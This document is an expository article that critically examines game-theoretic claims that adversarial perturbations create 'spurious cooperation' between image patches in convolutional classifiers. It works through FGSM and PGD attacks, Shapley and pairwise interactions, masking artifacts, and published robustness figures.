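# Spurious and meaningful feature cooperation in convolutional networks under adversarial perturbation

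## Adversarial perturbations and the claim of spurious cooperation

A convolutional network is a type of neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "shark" or "container ship". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make such a classifier give a wrong label. The change is often too faint for a person to notice, but it works on almost any image if the network was trained only on ordinary ones. Researchers have known about this effect for more than a decade and still disagree about what goes wrong inside the network. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) use game theory in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* to propose that a network relies on parts of an image working together, and that a perturbation replaces this useful cooperation with a useless or harmful kind.

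### From local filters to a class score

The basic component of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three. The network places the filter over each position in the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight above it and adds the products. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives zero on a patch of uniform grey, but 450 on a patch with pixels of value 50 on the left and 200 on the right. It responds to vertical edges anywhere in the image because its weights are the same at every position. An activation function then transforms the result. The most common one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, any stack of filters would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of pixels.

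Each layer applies many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to their outputs. With three-by-three filters, each output of the second layer depends on a five-by-five square of pixels, and each output of the third depends on a seven-by-seven square, so deeper layers can respond to larger patterns. For each class, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The softmax function converts these sums, called class scores, into probabilities that add up to one.

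Probabilities are awkward for measuring influence because they bunch up near 0 and 1. Sumiyasu and colleagues use the log-odds of the true class, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability the network gives that class. The log-odds are 0 at P = 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two class scores. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the experiments, has 1,000 classes, so the network can choose a class with a probability well below 0.5, and negative log-odds do not necessarily mean a wrong label.

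### How an attack changes the pixels

A digital image usually stores three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who works within the L-infinity norm may change every value, all 150,528 of them in a typical network input of 224 by 224 pixels, but none by more than a limit, epsilon. Sumiyasu and colleagues set epsilon at 16/255, or 16 levels on the scale. The L2 norm instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, which allows a large change to a few values.

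The attacker computes the gradient of the loss to choose a direction for each value. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, and each gradient entry is the rate at which the loss would change as one colour value increased. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full epsilon in that direction. The paper attributes the method's success to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Suppose a classifier adds up its 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.0001. If every input shifts by one level in the harmful direction, the score moves by about 15. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04.

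Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many smaller ones. They called this the basic iterative method, though it is now usually called the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM. At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient on the current image, moves every value by a small amount (one level in their experiments) and clips the result so that no value is more than epsilon from its original or outside the range 0 to 255. For an epsilon of 16, their rule gives 20 steps. The table shows four invented colour values through step 18.

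| Original value | After 17 steps | Gradient | After adding the step | Allowed range | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | +0.80 | 128 | 104–136 | 128 |
| 64 | 80 | +0.02 | 81 | 48–80 | 80 |
| 250 | 255 | +0.30 | 256 | 234–255 | 255 |
| 30 | 21 | −0.50 | 20 | 14–46 | 20 |

The step depends only on the sign of the gradient, so gradients of 0.80 and 0.02 produce the same step. The perturbation therefore spreads over the whole image, including places where the network is barely sensitive. It could still consist of thousands of small, unrelated patterns, so its spread does not make it a "global" pattern in any interesting sense.

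Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the iterated method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of optimising under a constraint, with clipping as the projection. They started it from random points within the allowed region rather than from the clean image. In one experiment they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly equal, although the end points lay about as far apart as randomly chosen ones. A measurement on one attacked copy of an image therefore samples one of many perturbations that would have raised the loss by a similar amount. Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its usual form, in which an attack perturbs each training image to raise the loss as far as epsilon allows, and training then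 adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

Sumiyasu and colleagues ran I-FGSM on 1,000 images that ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 65.2% of them with epsilon at a quarter of one level, on 99.6% at one level and on all of them at two. Their cooperation measurements use an epsilon of 16 levels. Kurakin and colleagues judged that people perceive perturbations up to that size as slight noise, if at all, so the choice is defensible as an attack. But some of the change in cooperation may not have been necessary to produce the wrong label.

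### The present vulnerability of convolutional networks

Standard networks, which are trained only on clean images, are about as easy to fool as they were a decade ago. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and an L-infinity attack removed practically all of its accuracy. Adversarially trained networks do much better but still lose a good deal of accuracy, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report for two convolutional networks on ImageNet in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The adversarially trained networks in the table were attacked with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the field uses as a common test.

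| Network | Training | Images | Epsilon | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | standard | CIFAR-10 | about 8/255 | 74.5% | 0.2% | Stalder and colleagues |
| WRN-94-16 | adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | Stalder and colleagues |
| ResNet-101 | adversarial | ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L | adversarial | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |

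The WRN-94-16 figure is close to the best achieved so far, and reaching it took 500 million artificial training images. Most defended networks score well below it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 adversarially trained models, not all of them convolutional. Under attack, the 98 models tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 averaged 53.4% accuracy, and the 30 tested on ImageNet at 4/255 averaged 46.7%. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, where the ImageNet models scored on average 8.5 percentage points below standard networks of the same architecture.

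Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a convolutional network with random weights that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. They prove that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step flips the sign. The step's L2 length is on the order of the input's L2 length divided by the square root of the number of input values. For an image with 150,528 values, that is about 1/388 of the image's length, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. No attack can flip the sign with an essentially smaller perturbation.

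With high probability, the network's output at the original image is within a constant a of zero, and its slope there is at least a constant C. The slope also changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. An attacker who follows the slope over that distance therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to carry it past zero. Most of the paper proves these bounds on the slope. An earlier proof, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025), covers some networks with ReLU, but Daniely and Mehalel note that it needs larger perturbations and does not show how to find them.

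"Most" in the title of the 2026 paper refers to networks with random weights. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not grow too much and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet violates several of these assumptions. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer too much from vulnerability alone, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about any class and so has no useful cooperation that a perturbation could disrupt.

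### Shape and texture, local and global

The claim about cooperation also uses four words from the study of vision: shape, texture, local and global. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, reproduces a composite picture that can illustrate all four, with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Shape is the outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts, in this case those of a cat. Texture is the pattern that covers a surface, in this case wrinkled grey hide. A feature is local if a small region of the image is enough to identify it, and global if it depends on regions far apart. A single wrinkle is local texture and the tip of an ear is local shape. The way the hide continues over the whole body is global texture, and the contour from ears to tail is global shape. Borji's paper, openly an opinion piece, uses the picture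 to argue that convolutional networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape.

### The claim and its three parts

Sumiyasu and colleagues applied I-FGSM to ImageNet photographs and measured how much more or less two square patches add to the log-odds of the true class together than separately. For ResNet-18, they found strongly negative values when most of the image was visible. They conclude from this that perturbations "create spurious cooperation for the model by global shapes and textures", at the expense of the meaningful cooperation that a correct label depends on.

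Three statements are folded into that conclusion:

- Meaningful cooperation is lost.
- New cooperation is created.
- The new cooperation consists of global shapes and textures.

"Meaningful" here refers only to cooperation that raises the score of the true class on a clean image, whether or not a person would recognise the pattern involved. What raises that score can differ from what a person would recognise, even in adversarially trained networks. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of such networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated to make it disagree with another network, each network matched individual choices about half the time, which is chance level. The majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

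The attack's success does not imply any of the three statements. In the classifier that only adds up its inputs, the log-odds of two classes are a sum, so any two patches contribute the same amount together as they do separately. That classifier has no cooperation, yet a perturbation easily makes it misclassify.

Showing that meaningful cooperation is lost would require following the same pairs of patches from a clean image to its attacked copy and finding that positive values shrink or disappear. A lower average is weaker evidence, because new negative values would reduce it even if every positive value survived. One would also need to test whether the loss affects the classification, for instance by restoring the cooperation and checking whether the correct label returns.

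Showing that a perturbation creates cooperation requires finding it in the attacked image between patches that had almost none in the clean one. Suppose a pair's value goes from +0.8 to −0.5. A helpful pattern may have vanished and a harmful one taken its place, or the perturbation may have turned a single existing pattern against the true class. These cases cannot be distinguished using the log-odds of the true class. Measurements on the class that the network now wrongly prefers would help, since a newly created pattern should raise that class's score. A comparison with random noise of the same size would also help, by showing how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the pixels.

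The measurement supports the statement about global shapes and textures least directly. A count of visible patches shows how much of the image is present, but not what the patches depict or how far apart the cooperating ones are. Sumiyasu and colleagues take the link to shape and texture from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, so this part of the claim can be no better supported than that work. A direct test would alter the image, for example by breaking up the outline while keeping the surface pattern, and check whether the new cooperation disappears. The statement also seems hard to reconcile with Borji's finding that small perturbations leave the edges in a photograph of a panda almost intact, so the object's visible shape hardly changes. If a perturbation does create global shape, it must do so in the network's response to the image, not in anything a person could see.

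## How cooperation between parts of an image is defined and computed

Game theory has a method for calculating how much each player contributed to a group's reward. Sumiyasu and colleagues apply it to images by treating square patches as the players and the network's output as the reward. A 16-by-16 grid divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. For any set of patches S, the experimenter masks all the other patches with an average colour and runs the network on the result to get the reward, f(S). Sumiyasu and colleagues use the log-odds of the true class as the reward. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the earlier study of attacks that they build on, used the logarithm of that class's probability.

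### The contribution of one patch

A patch's effect on the reward depends on which other patches are visible. Suppose a photograph of a car shows one wheel in patch 1 and another in patch 2. Revealing either wheel alone raises the network's log-odds of "car" by 1, and revealing both raises them by the same total of 1. Patch 1 adds 1 if it is revealed first and nothing if patch 2 is already visible.

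Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953: reveal the players in a random order, record how much each one changes the reward as it appears, and average over all possible orders. Each wheel gets 0.5. For n patches, the Shapley value of patch i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S+i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out patch i. |S| is the number of patches in S, and S+i is S with patch i added. The fraction is the share of the n! possible patch orders in which the patches before i are exactly those in S. The Shapley values of all the patches add up to the reward for the whole image minus the reward for a fully masked one.

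### The interaction of a pair

To find out whether patches i and j cooperate, the experimenter needs four masked images that share the same context S:

Δf(i,j,S) = f(S+i+j) − f(S+i) − f(S+j) + f(S)

Suppose the log-odds of "cat" are −1.0 with only the context visible, 0.5 with an ear added, 0.2 with an eye added and 2.6 with both. The ear alone adds 1.5 and the eye alone adds 1.2, for a sum of 2.7, but together they add 3.6. Δf is the difference, 0.9.

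The interaction of order s is the average of Δf over all contexts of s patches. In an image with n patches, a context can contain from 0 to n − 2 patches, and the overall interaction I(i,j) is the unweighted average over these n − 1 orders. Equivalently, I(i,j) is the Shapley value of patch i when patch j is always visible, minus its Shapley value when j is always masked.

A negative Δf on an attacked image may come from a harmful combination of patches or from two patches that each carry the same evidence. Sumiyasu and colleagues interpret a negative Δf as two patches that jointly lower the score. But for the two wheels with no context, Δf is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 even though each wheel alone raises the score, because the wheels are redundant. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form. "A or B" equals A plus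 B minus "A and B", so a network that needs only one of two things produces a negative interaction between them.

### How the orders add up to the score

Ren and colleagues prove that the score of the whole image is a weighted sum of interactions, plus the effects of single patches. The weights are easiest to understand by imagining that the patches appear one at a time in random order. The first patch changes the reward by some average amount. If patches never interacted, every later patch would change it by the same amount on average. An average interaction of order 0 changes the gain from the second patch, and that change carries over to all the gains after it, n − 1 gains in all. An average interaction of order m carries over to the last n − 1 − m gains. At the highest order, n − 2, it affects only the gain from the very last patch. Therefore

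f(N) = f(∅) + Σ [ f(i) − f(∅) ] + Σ (n − 1 − m) × (average interaction of order m)

where N is the whole image and ∅ the fully masked one. The first sum runs over the patches and the second over the orders. Ren and colleagues write the same thing pair by pair. They give each interaction of order m the weight (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)) and count every pair twice, once as (i,j) and once as (j,i).

With 256 patches, the factor n − 1 − m is 255 at order 0, 128 at order 127, 12 at order 243 and 1 at order 254. An average interaction of −0.1 therefore lowers the score by 12.8 at order 127 but by only 0.1 at order 254. The claim of spurious cooperation is based on a graph of unweighted interactions, which does not show how much each order contributes to the wrong label.

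To compare a clean image with its attacked copy, we subtract one sum from the other. The fully masked images are identical, so f(∅) cancels. Ren and colleagues also drop the single-patch effects, reasoning that one pixel or patch usually matters little. This is risky because 256 small effects can add up to a large one. In the earlier classifier that only adds up its inputs, the attack changes each patch's contribution by only 0.06, yet these dropped terms account for the entire change of 15 in the score.

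The same step-by-step picture yields a simple formula for the average interaction. Let R(k) be the mean reward over all ways of choosing k visible patches. The average interaction of order m, taken over all pairs, is then

R(m + 2) − 2R(m + 1) + R(m)

This is how sharply the mean reward curve bends at that point. Calculating it requires knowing how many patches were visible each time, but not which ones.

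### Two invented attacks on four patches

In a hypothetical clean image of four patches, each visible patch adds 1 to the reward, so a set S of visible patches has reward f(S) = |S|. Each patch contributes the same amount whatever else is visible, so all interactions are zero. Attack A subtracts 6 from the reward only when all four patches are visible. Attack B subtracts 6 whenever patches 1 and 2 are both visible. Both attacks lower the reward of the whole image from 4 to −2.

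| | R(0) | R(1) | R(2) | R(3) | R(4) | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −2 |
| Attack B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under attack A, the interaction of any pair with the other two patches as context is −2 − 3 − 3 + 2 = −6. With less context, the attack has no effect and the interaction is zero. Under attack B, patches 1 and 2 have an interaction of −6 in every context and the other five pairs have none, so the average is −1 at each order. The weights for orders 0, 1 and 2 are 3, 2 and 1, so attack A lowers the output by 1 × 6 = 6 and attack B lowers it by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

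The two attacks lower the score equally, but attack A produces an average interaction twice as large. The gap can be far larger in an image of 256 patches, which has 32,640 pairs. An attack that lowers the score by 6 points only when all patches are visible gives an average interaction of −6 at the highest order. An attack that lowers it by 6 points through a single pair, or evenly across all pairs, gives an average of −6/32,640, or about −0.0002, at every order. On a graph scaled to show the first kind of attack, the second would look like a flat line at zero.

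Even in the small image, the median doesn't show the effect of attack B. Under that attack, five of the six pairs have no interaction, so the median is 0 at every order, while attack A has a median of −6 at order 2. Sumiyasu and colleagues plot medians of Δf and the range that contains the middle half of the values, so their graphs show damage that depends on nearly the whole image much better than damage that works through a few pairs.

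The interactions would be the same whether patches 1 and 2 were neighbours or in opposite corners, and whether they contained an outline, fur or plain sky, because order measures only how much of the image must be visible for an effect to appear.

In practice, high-order interactions are also measured between nearby patches. Sumiyasu and colleagues chose each pair so that one patch was within two patches of the other. This rule comes from *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which adopted it because networks usually have stronger interactions between neighbours. On a 16-by-16 grid, at most 2,610 of the 32,640 pairs qualify. The centres of two such patches are no more than 28 pixels apart horizontally or vertically, in an image 224 pixels wide. The published graphs therefore describe how neighbouring patches cooperate at every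 order, with only the size of the context increasing.

### AND interactions

Pairs are an indirect way to describe an effect that needs four patches at once. AND interactions describe such effects directly. An AND interaction belongs to a set of patches and appears only when all of them are visible. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with the phrase "raining cats and dogs", whose four words together push a language model towards the meaning "heavy rain". Masking any one of them removes the effect. For a set S, the formula is

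AND(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × f(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a single patch, it gives f(i) − f(∅). For a pair, it gives f(i+j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(∅), which is the pair's interaction of order 0. For a larger set, the alternating signs remove everything its smaller subsets already account for. The reward for any masked image equals the sum of the AND interactions of all sets fully visible in it.

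In the four-patch games, each patch on its own has an AND interaction of 1. Attack A adds one interaction of −6 for the set of all four patches, and attack B adds one of −6 for the set of patches 1 and 2. These interactions describe both attacks completely and, unlike the average pairwise interactions, show which patches are involved.

The size of the set is also called its order, but this differs from the order of a pairwise interaction. Δf(i,j,S) is the sum of the AND interactions of all sets that contain i, j and otherwise only patches from the context S. An effect that needs four particular patches therefore contributes to the interaction between any two of them whenever the context includes the other two. The table shows how often this happens for random contexts of different sizes in an image of 256 patches.

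| Patches the effect needs | Order 13 | Order 127 | Order 243 | Order 254 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 25% | 92% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.3% | 70% | 100% |

An effect that needs just four patches, or less than 2% of the image, is almost absent at low orders and almost fully present at order 243. A strong high-order interaction may therefore come from a small pattern that random masking usually breaks up, such as an eye and the fur around it, rather than from something that extends over the whole image.

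Computing all the AND interactions requires running the network on every masked version of the image, and 256 patches have 2^256 subsets, a number with 78 digits. Deng and colleagues computed them all for networks trained on tabular data with only 12 and 10 input variables, and found that most were close to zero. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that under certain conditions a well-trained network has only a few sizeable AND interactions. They also report that, in earlier work, small amounts of noise in the input could change which large sets had an effect. They add that the description is no longer unique if it also includes OR interactions, which appear when any patch of a set is visible. When they extracted both types twice from the same language model and sentence, starting from different initial values, only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions in one list appeared in the other.

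If random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation also rearranges the large sets, then new high-order effects in an attacked image are not evidence that the attack targeted them.

### An argument from information theory

Ren and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why attacks should affect high-order interactions most. In their Proposition 1, they replace the reward f(S) with the average entropy of the predicted class, given the patches in S. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 0 when the class is certain and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. They prove that the interaction of order m is then a conditional mutual information, which is the information that patches i and j share about the class, given the m patches of the context. They argue that high-order interactions are affected more because they depend on more patches, all of which the attack has perturbed.

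The identity is correct, although the printed proof reverses both the sign of the entropy and the sign convention for the shared information, and the two changes cancel. Suppose there are two equally likely classes. If patches i and j each reveal the class, the entropy is 1 bit with neither visible and 0 with either or both. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1, and the patches are redundant. If the class instead depends on whether the two patches match, the entropy stays at 1 bit with only one visible and falls to 0 with both. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. True cooperation therefore has a negative sign when entropy is the reward and a positive sign when log-odds is.

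Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments use a different reward, the log-probability of the true class. In an appendix, they argue that it tends to rise when entropy falls, provided that the prediction is correct. A successful attack makes the prediction incorrect. With two classes, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits. A network that gives it 0.01 has the same entropy, but the log-probability drops from −0.01 to −4.6. Their argument therefore provides little information about the reward on images that the network confidently misclassifies.

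The final step, which infers greater damage from larger contexts, is also informal and not part of the proof. In the classifier that adds up its inputs, a high-order context contains hundreds of perturbed patches, yet all the interactions remain zero. Under attack B, the average interaction is the same at every order. Whether an attack mainly affects high orders depends on the network and the attack, so it has to be measured.

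### Attacks that masking removes

A more serious problem is that masking disrupts the attack. The attacker computes the perturbation from the gradient on the whole image. Masking then replaces some patches with grey, which removes their part of the perturbation and leaves the remaining changes in an image they were not computed for. If the perturbation works only when it is nearly complete, the mean reward for the attacked image will stay close to that for the clean image until most patches are visible, and then fall. Such a curve bends downward most sharply at the highest orders, which would produce a strongly negative high-order interaction whatever the network was responding to.

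The reward adds to the effect. A network with 1,000 classes usually has little evidence for the true class when only a few patches are visible, so an attack can remove much more evidence when the image is almost fully visible. Both influences push the difference between clean and attacked images towards high orders.

An experiment by Ren and colleagues shows how fragile attacks are. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, then removed some of the pixels at random and filled each gap with the average of the surrounding pixels. For comparison, they masked a single square covering a quarter of the image. The table gives the share of attacked images that returned to the correct label.

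| Network | Training | One square, 25% of pixels | Scattered, 10% | Scattered, 20% | Scattered, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 7.1% | 19.6% | 35.6% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 10.6% | 28.5% | 45.5% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 23.9% | 22.5% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 24.3% | 23.2% | 35.2% | 41.5% |

They take these results as evidence that attacks work through high-order interactions. They prove in an appendix that removing a tenth of the patches eliminates every interaction with a context larger than about nine tenths of the image, while lower-order interactions lose only some of their weight. But this is true by definition, since a context cannot include removed patches. Saying that the attack works through high-order interactions is therefore close to restating that it fails when some of the image is missing, so the experiment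 cannot show that high-order interactions explain the failure.

The comparison with the square suggests that the number of missing pixels is not all that matters. For the standard ResNet-18, masking a single block containing a quarter of the pixels corrects 7.1% of the images, while removing a fifth of the pixels at scattered points corrects 35.6%. A likely reason is that filling scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels smooths the image, which weakens a fine-grained perturbation everywhere and leaves the object recognisable. A large square may hide the object itself. Stopping each attack at its first success also left the images close to the border between two labels, where a small disturbance is enough to restore the right label. The figures would probably be lower for the stronger attacks used to measure interactions.

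The objection can be partly answered, because the definition does not force the damage to appear at high orders. The adding classifier and attack B demonstrate this, and Ren and colleagues found the damage spread more evenly over the orders in adversarially trained networks. The high-order result therefore does tell us something about standard networks, namely that their attacked scores collapse late, as the last patches appear. It does not establish whether they collapse because patches have begun to cooperate in a new way or because the perturbation was incomplete until then.

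Ren and colleagues repeated their measurement with masked patches set to zero instead of the average value, and again found that attacks mainly affected high-order interactions. This rules out one particular mask colour as the cause, but the two colours may have been similar. Image classifiers usually receive images with the dataset's mean colour subtracted, so if the patches were set to zero after that step, both masks were almost the same grey. Either mask also erases the perturbation beneath it. Ren and colleagues also report a rise in the high-order interactions of the wrongly predicted class, but this does not settle whether that erasure explains the result, because an attack that works only when the whole perturbation is present would also raise the wrong class's score only when few patches are masked.

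Either of two changes to the procedure would help test whether the damage appears mainly at high orders because the attack and mask are mismatched. The experimenter could add the perturbation to the masked patches too, so that masking removes parts of the photograph but none of the attack. Alternatively, the attacker could compute a new perturbation for each masked image. If the damage then moved to lower orders, the mismatch would explain the earlier result. If it stayed at high orders, the case for a change in cooperation would be much stronger.

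### Masked images as inputs

Networks learn from whole photographs, so their output on a partly grey image may not reflect how they use the visible parts. Masking also creates an artificial edge wherever a visible patch meets a masked one. If a patch with pixel values of 240 lies to the right of a grey mask with values of 120, the vertical-edge filter described earlier gives a response of 360 along the border, although the photograph may have no edge there. A 16-by-16 grid has 480 borders between neighbouring patches. Masking half the patches at random turns about 240 of these borders into artificial edges, while masking 13 patches at random creates about 46.

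The problem is worst at low orders. At order 0, the network receives a grey field with at most two visible patches, which make up 0.8% of the image. Deng and colleagues observe that people can recognise almost nothing in such images, while networks still show strong interactions. They conclude that networks and people rely on different visual patterns. They may be right, but the network may also be responding to two bright squares on a grey background in a way that has little to do with how it handles real photographs.

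The arrangement of the visible patches also affects accuracy. Deng and colleagues compared scattered patches with the same number of patches in one central block, and neither arrangement was always more accurate. They suggest that scattered patches can do better because neighbouring patches often repeat the same information. The interaction measure uses only scattered contexts, so it averages over images in which most outlines are broken, except at the highest orders, where few patches are missing.

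Some of the distortion should cancel out, because the four images behind each Δf share the same context and one can use identical masks on a clean image and its attacked copy. It would cancel completely only if the artificial edges added a fixed amount to the reward, and this is not guaranteed in a network with nonlinear layers. High-order measurements are more trustworthy in this respect because their images are closest to real photographs, but the objection about incomplete perturbations also applies most strongly to them.

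### Cost and sampling

Computing interactions exactly is infeasible for images of this size, so researchers estimate them from samples. Sumiyasu and colleagues used 50 images from different classes, 200 pairs of patches per image, and 100 random contexts for each pair and order. They used 13 orders, from an empty context to a full one. Each Δf requires four runs of the network, so one set of images needs about 44 million runs. Researchers also use patches instead of pixels to reduce computation. A patch contains 588 colour values, which the calculation treats as a single player. It therefore counts any cooperation between pixels inside a patch, including most fine texture, as the effect of that patch and not as an interaction.

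The number of possible contexts differs greatly from one order to the next. There is a single context at order 0 and again at order 254, but there are more than 10^75 at order 127. Deng and colleagues use this difference to explain why, on clean images, interactions tend to be strong at low and high orders and weak in the middle. Training adjusts the network's weights along gradients, and the gradient for a middle-order interaction is an average over a vast number of contexts. If the contributions from separate contexts are independent and average zero, they largely cancel. The strength of learning at order m is then proportional to

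(n − m − 1) / [ n(n − 1) × √C(n − 2, m) ]

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts. With n = 256, this formula makes learning at order 13 about 50 billion times weaker than at order 0, which is far too steep. To match their measured curves, Deng and colleagues replaced n with a smaller number, arguing that a network's internal features are highly redundant. The explanation is plausible in outline, but the good fit partly reflects that choice.

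Averaging over contexts also complicates comparisons of interaction strength, the absolute value of an interaction. At order 254 there is only one context, so a pair keeps its full value. At order 127, positive and negative values from different contexts can offset each other. Even when the true average is zero, the average over a sample of 100 contexts will not be exactly zero, and taking the absolute value turns this error into apparent strength. Signed values do not have this bias. The graphs that Sumiyasu and colleagues base their claim on also avoid it, because they show individual values of Δf before averaging.

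Deng and colleagues tested whether the samples were large enough by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. Two estimates of interaction strength differed on average by less than 5% of their size with 100 contexts per pair, and by less than 10% with 200 pairs per image. The tests used AlexNet and VGG-16, two older convolutional networks, on sets of small images. They measured only how much estimates of relative strength varied for a given image. A graph based on 50 images also varies with the choice of images, and an error that would hardly affect a measure of strength can change the sign of a value close to zero.

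## Measurements on attacked images

Ren and colleagues attacked six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet-50-4, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They tested a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. They used PGD with an epsilon of 32/255 and a step size of 2/255. Some attacks pushed the prediction toward a particular wrong class, while others only pushed it away from the true one.

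The same attack can affect one network much more than another, so Ren and colleagues adjusted the perturbations to have about the same effect on each network. In the untargeted attacks, each perturbation lowered the true class's logit by about 8 points. The perturbations could still differ in size between networks.

### Interactions for the true class

In the standard ResNet-18, the average interaction of order 0.95n fell from 0.01 on clean images to −0.059 on attacked ones. Here n is the number of patches, 256, so the context at this order contains about 243 patches. Interactions of orders below 0.5n fell only a little. Interactions in the other networks also fell most at high orders.

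A proof in the supplement shows that the average interaction of order m is the change in a patch's average contribution when the number of other visible patches goes from m to m + 1. An interaction of −0.059 therefore means that each additional visible patch reduces this contribution by 0.059. If the interaction stayed the same, ten more patches would reduce it by about 0.6, while in a clean image they would raise it by 0.1.

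The averages that Ren and colleagues publish fit two accounts of the attack. The average interaction fell from 0.01 on clean images to −0.059 on attacked ones. Removing all cooperation would only bring it to zero, which suggests that the attacked image contains something harmful. But the perturbation may have removed only the positive interactions. If half the pairs had an interaction of +0.138 and the other half −0.118, the clean average would be 0.01. Removing the positive interactions and leaving the negative ones unchanged would lower it to −0.059 without any new cooperation.

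Their reward also hides useful cooperation in clean images. It is the log-probability of the true class, which cannot rise above zero. When a network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the log-probability is already −0.01. Patches that together multiplied the odds of that class by ten would raise this reward by less than 0.01, but they would raise the log-odds by 2.3. The small clean value at 0.95n therefore does not show that the network had little useful cooperation to lose.

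The reward by itself produces negative interactions far too small to explain the measured fall. They arise because, with 1,000 classes, the log-probability is not a simple sum over patches even if every class score is. If an attack adds 9 points to a wrong class's score, spread evenly over 256 patches that otherwise do not interact, the resulting interaction between two patches is at most (9/256)² / 4, or about 0.0003. The measured fall is more than 200 times as large, so it must come from the network's response to the masked images. One possibility is that masking breaks the attack.

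### How much each order contributes

The supplement also gives the change in the standard ResNet-18's interactions at eleven orders, each as a share of the total. The table shows seven of them. The last column gives each share multiplied by n − 1 − m, the factor that converts an average interaction into an effect on the score. These products are scaled so that the value at order 0.95n is 1.

| Order | Share of the total change | Factor | Relative effect on the score |
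|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 229 | 0.2 |
| 0.3n | 0.8% | 178 | 0.3 |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 127 | 0.6 |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 76 | 1.1 |
| 0.8n | 10.3% | 50 | 1.1 |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 25 | 1.2 |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 12 | 1.0 |

The interactions change most at the highest orders, but the effect on the score is nearly constant from 0.7n upwards. Interpolating between the measured orders gives a rough estimate of how much each range contributes to the damage. Orders from 0.1n to 0.5n account for about 23%, orders from 0.5n to 0.8n for 48%, and orders from 0.8n to 0.95n for 29%. Above 0.95n the factor is too small to change these shares much. The estimate assumes that interactions fell at every order.

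Ren and colleagues conclude that attacks on standard networks mainly affect high-order interactions. This also holds for the score if "high" means that more than half the image is visible. Sumiyasu and colleagues base their claim on the range from 0.8n to 1.0n, but that range probably accounts for less than half of the damage. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, more than half of the damage comes from orders below 0.5n.

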